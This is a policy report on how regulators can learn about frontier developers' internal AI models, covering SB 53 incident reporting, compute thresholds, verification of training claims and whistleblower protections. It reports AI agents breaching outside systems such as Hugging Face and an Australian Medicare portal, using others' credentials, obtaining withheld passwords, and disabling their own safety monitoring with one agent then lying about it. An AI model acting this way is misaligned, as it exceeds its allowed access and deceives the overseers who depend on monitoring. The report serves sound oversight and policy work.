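Shortly after the breach became public, KQED warned that silence from companies such as Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI did not mean that their models had never escaped. Within days, Constantin writes, Anthropic and Meta disclosed breakouts of their own. Mission Local describes these as cases in which AI systems gained unauthorized access to other organizations' working systems. The statute did not require these disclosures, and their timing suggests that OpenAI's disclosure had made it easier for the companies to come forward, or more awkward to stay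 silent.

OpenAI later published a series of cases in which its agents had misbehaved. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) put the total at 19 by October 16. Most dated from May or June, so outsiders learned of many of them three to five months late. Mission Local cites a Reuters investigation that tied the company to another incident in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed, when autonomous agents hijacked a German website.

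Two later cases resemble SB 53's fourth kind of incident more closely than the Hugging Face breach does. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied it. This involved both monitoring and deception, but the agent lied after weakening the monitoring, so a lawyer could argue that it had not used deception to weaken it. OpenAI said the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence. If so, it would also be hard to show that the behavior materially increased catastrophic risk.

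In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but nobody told the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

A minor breach with no injuries would not have met the first three parts of California's definition. Even if OpenAI had reported it to Cal OES, SB 53 would not have required anyone to warn the victim, and the law does not name foreign governments among those with whom officials may share a report. A duty to notify victims promptly would have been more useful to Australia than a faster report to Cal OES.

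### OpenAI's proposal to extend SB 53

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants the law to require developers to monitor frontier models "under training or evaluation" for potential serious incidents. It also wants stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

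There is good evidence that more monitoring would help. OpenAI had automated monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but did not run them on the evaluations that led to the breach. It estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. But OpenAI received an alert on June 27, and its staff let the evaluation continue. Monitoring is of limited use without a rule about who must act on alerts.

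OpenAI proposes a narrow definition of a serious incident, limited to conduct that could get past "a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This covers the Hugging Face breach and, because of the word "could", near misses such as the one on May 13, when an agent in training used another person's exposed credential to search Hugging Face for a file. Monitoring for such conduct might have given OpenAI about two months' warning that its agents would use other people's accounts.

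But the definition would not cover an attack confined to the developer's own systems, because no third party would be involved. It would therefore exclude the agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring and the early versions of Claude Mythos Preview that obtained passwords Anthropic had withheld. It would also exclude a model that sabotaged its developer's safety research, or one that destroyed another company's data without revealing any of it. Several of the main dangers of internal use begin inside the developer, where the proposal would require no monitoring.

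Focusing on training and evaluation also misses part of the problem with the current law. SB 53's definition of an incident does not exclude models that a developer is still testing. An amendment could usefully clarify that planned training counts toward the threshold of 10^26 operations, since a model midway through training may not yet have reached it. But the main obstacles in the Hugging Face case were the requirements for injury and catastrophic risk, which a duty to monitor would not by itself remove. California would also need to require developers to report what they find.

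Some critics object to the cost of new requirements. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, that they could form a "moat" protecting established companies from smaller rivals. OpenAI made much the same argument in 2025, when it warned California's governor that early-stage companies often could not absorb such costs. It now says its new safeguards have required substantial engineering work and delayed its research.

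This objection has some merit, since the duty to report incidents applies to every frontier developer, not only the large ones. But a company that can afford to train a frontier model is unlikely to be very small. Kimura also accepts that the protections may be necessary even if they benefit OpenAI.

Others think incident reporting is not enough. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that what OpenAI knew, and when, was still an open question. METR and Redwood could not answer it because OpenAI limited the period they could study. That period was July 7 to 13 according to Fortune (2026), or June 26 to July 13 according to Mission Local. Either would exclude the warning signs in May. California's attorney general has announced an investigation, which could go further if it obtains OpenAI's internal records.

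### What incident reports leave out

OpenAI's disclosures showed that at least two internal-only models existed, but provided much less information about whether the company had properly assessed them before using them. SB 53 does not require developers to state in an incident report when they last assessed the model, what they concluded, or whether they had included the model in a summary to Cal OES. Officials receive both documents and could compare the report with the latest summary, but the comparison may be inconclusive if neither names the model.

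A low number of incident reports is also poor evidence of safety, because developers can report only what they notice. Suppose Larkspur's monitor detects 191 of every 200 dangerous actions by its internal model L-7 in the sessions it checks. If L-7 took 20 such actions in a quarter, Larkspur would notice about 19 by monitoring every session, but only about 11 by monitoring 60% of them. A regulator that treated fewer reports as a good sign would therefore reward Larkspur for monitoring less.

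Outside victims can make up for some of this, as Hugging Face did when it detected the July breach before OpenAI understood what its models had done. But they can detect only attacks that reach them. When agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research network on July 19, no outsider could have noticed. If OpenAI's alert had failed, nobody would have known there was anything to report.

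## What compute records and public traces can reveal

Even a model that appears in no summary or incident report needs thousands of computer chips to train and run. These chips are expensive, use a lot of power and often belong to another company, so outsiders may have records of their use. Lawmakers also rely on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to decide which models their laws cover.

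### How to estimate training compute

The usual formula is for "dense" models, which use all their parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on every token, a short piece of text such as a word or part of one:

> training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

For each token, the model needs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

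Suppose Larkspur's public model, L-6, has 400 billion parameters and was trained on 30 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13), or 7.2 × 10^25 operations. Larkspur then trained L-6 further to make its internal model, L-7, using another 3.5 × 10^25 operations. L-7 exceeds California's threshold of 10^26 operations only if both stages count, for a total of 1.07 × 10^26.

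Chip records provide a second estimate. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and training might achieve 40% of that. A cluster of 25,000 H100s would perform 10^19 operations a second and finish L-6 in about 83 days. L-7 would need about 40 more days. An examiner with both the model's design and the chip logs could check whether the two estimates agreed.

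Outsiders usually have neither. Many recent models are also "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token. The formula still works roughly if one counts only these active parameters, but developers seldom publish how many there are.

### What California and the EU include

California's SB 53 counts reinforcement learning and later fine-tuning toward a model's total training compute. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a good score. Both of L-7's training stages therefore count, and L-7 is a frontier model under the law, but L-6 is not.

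The statute does not prescribe a method of counting, which matters when a model is close to the threshold. L-7 is 7% over, so an estimate 10% lower would exempt it. The European Commission's guidelines accept any method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%. An error of that size would not change L-7's status in Europe, where it has used more than ten times the 10^25 operations at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk, but it could change L-7's status in California.

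Developers must also decide which computation belongs to each stage. Reinforcement learning may use more computing power to generate a model's attempts than to train the model on them. The natural reading of SB 53 counts both, but a developer near the law's compute threshold might try to count only the training.

The EU AI Act's explanatory recitals also count the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training material that another model writes. California's SB 53 does not mention it. Suppose L-7's later training had taken only 2.5 × 10^25 operations, for a total of 9.7 × 10^25, and an older model of the same size had written 10 trillion tokens for it. At two operations per parameter per token, writing them would add 8 × 10^24 operations. The total would be 1.05 × 10^26 by the EU's method, but might remain under 10^26 by California's.

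### Anthropic's count

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed on December 4 that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations for most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan added that outside estimates had typically been too high. The disclosure gives lawmakers a reason to doubt that 10^26 is still the right threshold.

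A reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, shows how such an estimate can go wrong. The commenter, Vladimir_Nesov, had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 series with about 3 × 10^26 operations, partly by working out what model size would fit the company's profit margins. After the announcement, he suggested 450 billion active parameters instead of 650 billion, and 60 training tokens per parameter instead of 120. With those numbers, the formula gives about 7.3 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of the earlier figure. Both sets of assumptions had seemed consistent with public information.

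Anthropic counts training compute in roughly the same way as California's SB 53. According to backslashN, the company's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said the count includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage. It is less clear how Anthropic counted models that it built from earlier ones. For these models, SB 53 requires developers to add the compute for the preceding model, but a Chinese news report by 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), describes Anthropic's figure as the compute for a single training run. If Anthropic left out the earlier compute, some of its models could be above the statutory threshold. Nothing suggests that Anthropic left it out, but outsiders cannot check.

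The statement also covers only released models, so it leaves out the compute Anthropic used for its internal models, which are the hardest for regulators to learn about.

### What this means for laws based on compute

Anthropic is probably still subject to SB 53, because one model above the threshold is enough and Vladimir_Nesov believes the company's larger Mythos and Fable models are above it.

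If Anthropic trained its most capable internal model with 9 × 10^25 operations, it would not have to tell Cal OES about any assessment of that model. A new developer that kept every model below the threshold of 10^26 operations would not have to submit any summaries. Kaplan expects a developer may be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run, even if it does nothing to slow its own research.

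Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that training becomes about six times as efficient each year. If that continued, a level of ability that takes 10^26 operations today would need far fewer:

| Time from now | Operations needed for the same ability |
|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 |
| After one year | About 1.7 × 10^25 |
| After two years | About 2.8 × 10^24 |

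The compute required would fall below even the EU's threshold after about 15 months. A developer that always stopped just short of 10^26 operations would also get a much better model every year without triggering California's law.

These figures may exaggerate the decline. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his hypothetical example, one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations but four times as efficient at 10^25. If the second year's improvement were only fourfold because the run was smaller, the same ability would need 4.2 × 10^24 operations after two years, which is still less than half of the EU's threshold.

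Anthropic has been calling for a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers since June 2026, according to 机器之心. That would cover many more models, some of them harmless, but SB 53's revenue test would still exempt small companies from the heaviest duties. If the sixfold estimate is right, lawmakers would have to lower the threshold again after only about 15 months.

California's Department of Technology could recommend a lower threshold in its coming review of the definitions, and California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists a further review every year. The department should also look for simple definitions that developers can apply before they begin training, according to the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*.

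A compute threshold makes such early decisions possible, because a developer can plan a run's size but learns what the model can do only later. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed basing voluntary limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss alone would make a poor legal threshold, because a limit on it could catch a weaker model before a stronger one. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower, and so better, loss than its o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored 137 to o3's 149 on Anthropic's index of general ability.

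Kaplan also argues that a developer could make a model's loss look worse with almost no downside, whereas making its general ability look worse would mean selling an inferior product or lying. This argument is good for public models but weaker for internal-only ones, because no customer would notice if the developer made little effort to bring out the model's abilities in tests. Compute is a crude measure, but someone other than the developer may have seen the chips running. A law could use compute to decide which companies must answer questions, and then require those companies to report on all their strongest models, whatever their size.

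### Who could report compute

Several companies may know something about a training run:

| Who reports | What they could report | What they might miss or hide |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The model's size, training data, stages and purpose | Anything it prefers not to disclose |
| A cloud provider | How many chips a customer rented, where and for how long | What the customer used them for, and any chips it rented elsewhere |
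| A data center's owner | The number of chips, their power use and who occupied them | The division of work between training and running models |
| A chip manufacturer | Who bought the chips | Resales, rentals and everything the chips did |

A cloud provider would easily notice Larkspur renting 25,000 chips for four months, but it might not know whether Larkspur was using the chips to train one large model, train several small ones, or serve customers. If Larkspur divided L-7's training equally between two providers, each would see about 5.4 × 10^25 operations, and neither would have a reason to report a run above 10^26. To identify the full run, officials would have to combine the two providers' records and know that they concerned the same model.

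Reports from providers are also less useful when the developer is its own provider. Google designs AI chips, owns data centers, rents out computing power and trains frontier models, so no independent company has to know how Google uses its chips.

CSIS notes that the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an earlier and stricter bill, would have placed duties on compute providers as well as developers. The bill would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and to assess whether those customers intended to do so. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose duties only on developers.

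### The federal reporting duty that disappeared

For a little over a year, the US government had a better way to learn about unreleased models. In October 2023, President Joe Biden ordered the Commerce Department to require reports from companies training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. These companies also had to report how they protected the model from theft and the results of their safety tests. The requirement did not depend on release, so it could cover a model used only inside the company.

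The order also covered anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, which would take about 100,000 H100s, counted as above. Larkspur's 25,000 chips would not have qualified, even though they could train a model above the other threshold in four months.

In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to require the reports every quarter. Companies would have reported any such training or cluster, including those planned for the next six months, and then answered the department's questions within 30 days. The department had not finalized the rule when President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025.

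No general federal duty appears to have replaced it. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two AI safety bills that members of Congress outlined in November 2026, a revised FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, but neither is law. The nearest equivalent in force is the notice the EU requires when a model reaches 10^25 operations, though that requirement may not apply to models a developer never intends to release.

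In November, California's governor announced recommendations that would let the state cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI, and would require transparency about automated AI research. Hashim and colleagues report that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with the legislature on the recommendations from January. They also mention a possible limit on the share of companies' computing power that can go to research and development. Officials could hardly enforce such a limit without regular compute reports.

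### Checking a claim about training

Suppose Larkspur tells a regulator that it trained L-6 on certain data with 7.2 × 10^25 operations. Researchers have proposed ways to check such a claim without repeating the whole run. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a method in which the developer hands over its training data and code, along with copies of the model saved at intervals. The examiner picks a few intervals at random, repeats the training from the copy saved at the start of each, and checks that the result closely matches the next copy. Another test takes less compute. A model briefly does unusually well on text it has just learned from, so this pattern should be missing if the developer lied about the data it used in an interval.

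If Larkspur saved L-6 a thousand times at equal intervals during training, repeating ten of those intervals would take 7.2 × 10^23 operations, or about three weeks on 1,000 H100s. If Larkspur had lied about 5% of the intervals, the examiner would have about a 40% chance of picking at least one false interval (1 - 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40). Checking 50 intervals would raise the chance to 92% but take five times as much compute.

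A successful check is good evidence that the data and computing power Larkspur declared would produce L-6, but it provides no evidence about L-7 or any model that Larkspur did not declare. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) addresses this problem by proposing that each chip occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it is working on. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and ask the owner to match each fingerprint to a declared training run. They would also track who owned the chips, so that a developer could not simply hide some of them.

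Under both methods, the developer would have to keep enormous files, give the examiner access to the training data and model, and let the examiner use suitable chips. Shavit's proposal would also require changes to the chips' software and a reliable register of chip owners. Reinforcement learning would be harder to repeat than ordinary training, because the model may have used tools or worked with other programs that no longer behave the same way.

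Choi and colleagues tested their method on GPT-2 and other language models far smaller than today's frontier models. Nobody appears to have published a test of either approach on a complete frontier training run. A regulator could still ask developers to keep dated copies and logs now, since it cannot check a run later if the developer has deleted the evidence.

### How a developer divides its computing power

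A training total doesn't reveal what happens to a model afterwards. For internal use, it may be more informative to know how a developer divides its computing power between customers, its own staff and systems, and training. Suppose Larkspur reported these figures, in millions of chip-hours:

| | July–September | October–December |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 60 (60%) | 60 (46%) |
| Internal use | 15 (15%) | 45 (35%) |
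| Training | 25 (25%) | 25 (19%) |

Larkspur's internal use has tripled, though customers would have noticed no change and the training figure would not suggest a larger model. Larkspur may have handed much of its research to AI agents, let L-7 work for longer on each problem, or started using a larger model that it has not mentioned. Officials could not tell from the table which of these had happened, but they would know to ask about them.

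Charnock and colleagues point out that giving a model more computing power on a task can raise its effective ability far beyond what its training compute suggests. Their list of questions includes the share of internal computing power. This figure is narrower than the split above, and the developer would report it as an average over the month before publication.

They would let developers measure this in operations, chip-hours or tokens, so a developer could choose the unit that makes its figures look best. In the earlier example, L-7 used 62% of Larkspur's internal computing power. If it needs three times as much computing power per token as Larkspur's other models, it produced only about 35% of the tokens. A monthly average would also miss a large internal project that ended shortly before the month began. A regulator could fix both problems by choosing the unit and asking for figures covering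 the whole quarter.

Deciding what counts as research is harder. A model that tests a new product may also produce data for training its successor. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a definition for laws or voluntary commitments that limit how much computing power companies use to improve their models. The definition excludes narrow kinds of safety research and product development, but it counts some harmless work to keep companies from relabeling research as something else. It also excludes activities that use very little computing power. That exclusion makes sense for slowing AI progress, but less so for finding dangerous internal uses, some of which need little computing power.

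Charnock and colleagues warn that publishing how a company splits its computing power between internal use and customers could tip off rivals. Customers and investors might also object if the company sold less computing power to keep more for itself. A confidential report to a regulator would avoid most of these problems.

Anthropic has published a snapshot of how it allocates its computing power in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with measures of how much research AI performs and how well people oversee its agents. It also plans to let independent evaluators inside the company monitor such figures, but until they do, the public must rely on the company's own reporting.

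### Company filings, charts and proofs

Outsiders can also learn from documents that developers publish for other reasons. A company that sells shares to the public has to describe its business to investors, who can sue over material misstatements. Infobae reported that Anthropic said in its October 2026 securities filing that Claude accounted for over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that daily code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

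These figures are good evidence that Anthropic relies heavily on AI internally, and the risk of a lawsuit makes them more trustworthy than a claim on social media. But "Claude" refers to a family of models, so a reader cannot tell from the percentage how much of the code came from unreleased versions, what permissions those versions had, or whether anyone had assessed them. Now that Anthropic is publicly traded, it will have to report to investors every quarter, but it only has to disclose what matters to the value of their shares.

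Spending figures are even harder to connect with particular models. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At $2 an hour for an H100, and with the same 40% efficiency as before, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million, so Anthropic's quarterly spending could pay for about 70 such runs. But most of the money presumably went on serving customers, experiments and new equipment, so the total doesn't show how many secret models Anthropic trained, if any.

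Kaplan's charts are much more specific. 机器之心 reports that they include three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model, the strongest Anthropic was using internally, scored 186.3 on the company's index of general ability, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. Two weeks earlier, Pachocki had published a similar curve for OpenAI that included an unreleased model from November.

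This is unusually clear evidence that particular models exist and of how far ahead they are. But the charts label Anthropic's models only as internal, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the August one is Model 2 from that month's risk report. Cal OES would have the same difficulty matching them to a summary that did not name the models it covered. Anthropic also chose which models to include, so there may be others that the charts don't show.

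Mathematical results by unreleased models, such as the bound that Anthropic published in August, can also help establish when a developer was using a model, because the model must have been in use before the result was published. If a developer published such a proof in August and later told a regulator that it had first used the model in September, the regulator would know that the dates conflict.

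Outsiders must still trust the developer about which model found the proof, how much help people gave it and how many attempts it needed. A developer can also keep its results private, so regulators would learn most about the companies that publicize their successes.

None of these records or traces can show whether a developer assessed a model well. At most, a detailed compute log could add a measure of effort. Suppose L-7's log showed that Larkspur had used 2,000 chip-hours for safety tests in the week before giving staff access. That would be good evidence that Larkspur had tested something, and when. But it might have run the wrong tests, as Anthropic partly did in its 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview. Using ten times as many chip-hours on the same tests might not have revealed the problem.

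## What insiders can report, and to whom

Compute records can show that a developer ran tests, but often only people inside the company know which tests it skipped. Some insiders also know about models that appear in no summary or incident report. Several laws protect those who come forward, but the protection depends on their job, their employer, what they believe and whom they tell.

### What staff and contractors know

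Knowledge of an internal model is usually spread across several teams. Suppose Larkspur's staff start using L-8, the model it never intends to release, before anyone has assessed it. Different people might know different parts of the story:

| Fact | Who probably knows | What they may not know |
|---|---|---|
| L-8 exists | Training engineers and the infrastructure staff who assign chips | Whether Larkspur has told a regulator |
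| Staff began using it on a certain date | Infrastructure and security staff, from access logs | Whether anyone had tested it by then |
| Testers skipped or shortened a test | Risk evaluators, contractors and outside testers | Whether managers had a good reason |
| A summary sent to officials does not match the results | Whoever drafted the summary, and evaluators who have read it | Whether officials have already asked about it |

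Few people could give a full account. An outside tester might know that Larkspur cut a test from two weeks to three days, but not that staff were already using the model. But one fact could be enough for an investigator to know which log or test record to request.

### Whom SB 53 protects

SB 53's employee protections apply only at a "frontier developer", a company that has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. Employees may not know whether their employer qualifies. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, but San Francisco Public Press had also listed Anthropic, Google and Meta. Newer models have probably added companies to the institute's list since then.

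Once a company qualifies, its employees can also report dangers from its smaller models. This part of the California law defines catastrophic risk in terms of any "foundation model", a term with no compute threshold. An employee could therefore be legally protected when reporting a dangerous internal model that was too small to need a summary.

The law gives the strongest protection to a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Institute for Law & AI explains that this definition could cover only part of the safety team, or almost anyone who works on information security. The broad reading is plausible because, in this part of the law, a critical safety incident includes a theft of model weights that causes loss of property. A court may eventually have to decide which reading is correct.

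A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe, even if mistakenly, either that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53, for example by making a false statement in a summary.

The employee may tell the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or fix the problem. Cal OES is not on this list, although it holds the summaries that a report might contradict. The attorney general and Cal OES would therefore have to compare what they know to find a contradiction.

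Covered employees can also call the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), officials must keep the identities of callers and their employers confidential during the initial review. The committee does not mention any such duty after that. The Institute for Law & AI's claim that the outside channels have no confidentiality requirements is therefore too strong.

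Large developers must also provide an internal channel that covered employees can use anonymously. The company must update the person who made a report every month on its investigation, and share reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. The Institute for Law & AI points out that someone could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished them.

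An employee who sues must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. The court can block the punishment while the case continues and make a losing company pay the employee's legal fees. These rules favor the employee, because the company has most of the evidence about its own motives. The state's penalty for retaliation is much weaker, at no more than $10,000 per violation, or 0.002% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer.

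### Three people who learn of an unassessed model

Skipping L-8's assessment violates SB 53 if Larkspur promised one in its safety framework. Otherwise, there may be no violation to report, and an employee would have to base a report on the danger itself.

A risk evaluator at Larkspur is almost certainly a covered employee. If the framework promised an assessment, she can report the violation to the attorney general without showing that L-8 is dangerous. Without that promise, she needs a reasonable belief in a catastrophic risk, which is hard to form about a model nobody has tested. She might point to L-7's test results or L-8's permissions, but she has less evidence when Larkspur does less testing.

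An infrastructure engineer who sees L-8 in the access logs may not be a covered employee. If he is not, California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, provides much of the missing protection. It protects any employee who reports a suspected violation to a government agency, including Cal OES, or to someone in the company with authority over him or the power to investigate. SB 53 expressly preserves this right. But an access log shows only when people used L-8, so before reporting, he would be wise to read Larkspur's framework and find out whether anyone has tested the model.

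A contractor hired to attack L-8 and find its weaknesses may know more than the engineer, but neither law clearly protects her. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that contractors who work full-time for one company on long contracts could argue in court that they are employees. If she can't make that argument, she could still call the attorney general's hotline, but Larkspur could end her contract in response. The institute finds that companies that evaluate models for developers also lack clear protection.

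| | The framework promised an assessment | The framework made no such promise |
|---|---|---|
| Risk evaluator | Protected | Protected if she reasonably believes L-8 poses a catastrophic danger |
| Infrastructure engineer | Protected by the general law, and perhaps by SB 53 | Protected only if he is a covered employee and reasonably believes in such a danger |
| Contractor | Probably not protected | Probably not protected |

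### How the Legislature narrowed the law

Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and all employees. The expert group that Governor Newsom convened had recommended protecting contractors and other third parties, and the bill he vetoed in 2024 would have protected contractors too. In December 2025, San Francisco Public Press reported that amendments in the first week of September had narrowed the protections to employees in safety roles. The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, said he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name those involved.

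Some early supporters were disappointed. Margaux Ewen of the Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers, said the change threatened accountability in an industry with little regulation. Tracy Rosenberg of the privacy group Oakland Privacy objected to the law's high threshold for catastrophic risk, saying an employee would need "a crystal ball" to know that a risk met it.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, one of the bill's sponsors, replied that protecting too many people would make unfair use of the law more likely. He said the sponsors took seriously developers' concerns about trade secrets and about whistleblowers dragging them into disputes. This is a reasonable argument against protecting disclosures to the press. It is a weaker argument against protecting reports to the attorney general, because the public cannot request those reports and the requirement of reasonable cause already excludes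 baseless claims.

Wiener called SB 53's protection for reports about practices that break no law "a very bold new step", but San Francisco Public Press pointed out that American laws on aviation, cars and railways already protect such reports, including those by contractors. Under SB 53, a covered employee can report a catastrophic danger before any harm occurs. The Public Press was wrong to report that the law generally protects employees only after harm has occurred. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do require harm, but the law uses them to help define which employees are covered.

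Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's proposed ASSURE Act would strengthen California's protections.

### New York, Illinois and federal law

New York relies on its general whistleblower law instead of special protections for AI staff in the RAISE Act. The law protects people who reasonably believe they are reporting "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The Institute for Law & AI notes that it covers contractors and that a risk of significant harm to one person can be enough. Larkspur's contractor would be much better off if New York law governed her work, though many people who build frontier models work in California.

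Since 2025, Illinois' general Whistleblower Act has also covered good-faith reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, separately from anything the state's new AI law may add. The Act protects employees, so a contractor would again have to argue that she counts as an employee.

No general federal whistleblower law covers private companies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, explain that federal law protects government employees who report dangers, but usually protects private employees only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing. In their example, it is unclear whether the law would have protected an OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face breach and warned the government.

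The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects employees of publicly traded companies who report that their company has deceived investors. An Anthropic employee could use it if the company misled investors about its safety testing. But a skipped test on one internal model might not matter enough to investors to qualify.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would fill much of the federal gap. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025 with senators from both parties. It would protect people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. It would cover both current and former employees, according to his office's *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. His office later reported that 22 groups had written to the chair of the responsible Senate committee in support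 of the bill.

In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed a nearly identical amendment to the annual defense bill that also covered contractors. Congress almost always passes that bill, so this seemed the proposal's best chance. But according to the watchdog group POGO (2026), a vote to begin considering the Senate's version failed 50 to 46, and the Senate might negotiate with the House using only the text its committee had approved. The negotiators would then probably have to add the amendment themselves. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the committee's text with the version the House had passed. A draft of a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower protections.

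### Reporting to the AI Office

Anyone "professionally connected" to a provider of general-purpose models can report suspected violations of the EU AI Act through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. That should include contractors and outside testers. Whistleblowers can write in any EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous. Officials can ask follow-up questions through a secure inbox without learning who the person is.

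EU law has protected people who make these reports from retaliation since August 2, 2026. Before then, confidentiality was usually their main safeguard, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Officials should give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases, which is slow when staff may replace a model after a few weeks.

An infrastructure engineer in San Francisco can apparently use the tool, since the Commission's description does not limit it to people in Europe. But the EU's legal protections operate through member states' national laws, which an American employee would find difficult to enforce against an American employer. SB 53 does not list the AI Office among the bodies that may receive a report, and it is doubtful that "government agency" in California's general law includes a foreign one. The engineer might therefore lose protection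 by sending the AI Office information that he could safely have sent to California authorities.

An employee in Larkspur's Dublin office would have a much better claim to protection. Even then, the AI Office might be unable to act on the report if the AI Act did not cover L-8.

The AI Office still has good reason to want such reports. Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). An anonymous message from someone at OpenAI in late June could have reached officials weeks earlier, although they could not have used their enforcement powers until August.

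### What insiders have exposed

In the clearest known case, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft initially denied that the tests had used the model. After the article appeared, it confirmed that some had, and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

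This is good evidence that an insider can expose a missing review even when the company denies it was missing. But the tests involved members of the public, and Kokotajlo said the board had learned of them from reports of Bing's strange behavior. An internal-only model would have no outside users to complain.

A month later, The Washington Post reported, citing three unnamed people, that some of OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressure to rush tests of GPT-4o before its launch in May. A member of the team responsible for the tests confirmed that they took a single week and that the schedule was tight, but said there had been enough time. OpenAI denied cutting corners. The short schedule is therefore well established, but the claim that it made the tests inadequate is not.

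In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues use the case to show how hard it is to prove retaliation. The case did not involve missing tests, and her concerns probably would not have counted as a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

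No insider appears to have publicly exposed a skipped assessment of a model used only by its developer's staff. This could mean that developers rarely skip such assessments, or that the people who know have stayed silent or reported it confidentially. The California attorney general's anonymized annual reports, due from 2027, may provide the first evidence of how often people use the new protections.

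### Why internal models are harder to report

When a company rushes the tests of a public model, hundreds of people may know about the launch and its schedule. Far fewer may know about an internal-only model. Suppose 40 people at Larkspur know that L-8 exists, 12 of them know that testers skipped a test for sabotage, and five of those 12 are covered employees. An anonymous report that mentions the test leaves the company with at most 12 suspects. If only covered employees can use Larkspur's internal channel, a report made through it leaves at most five.

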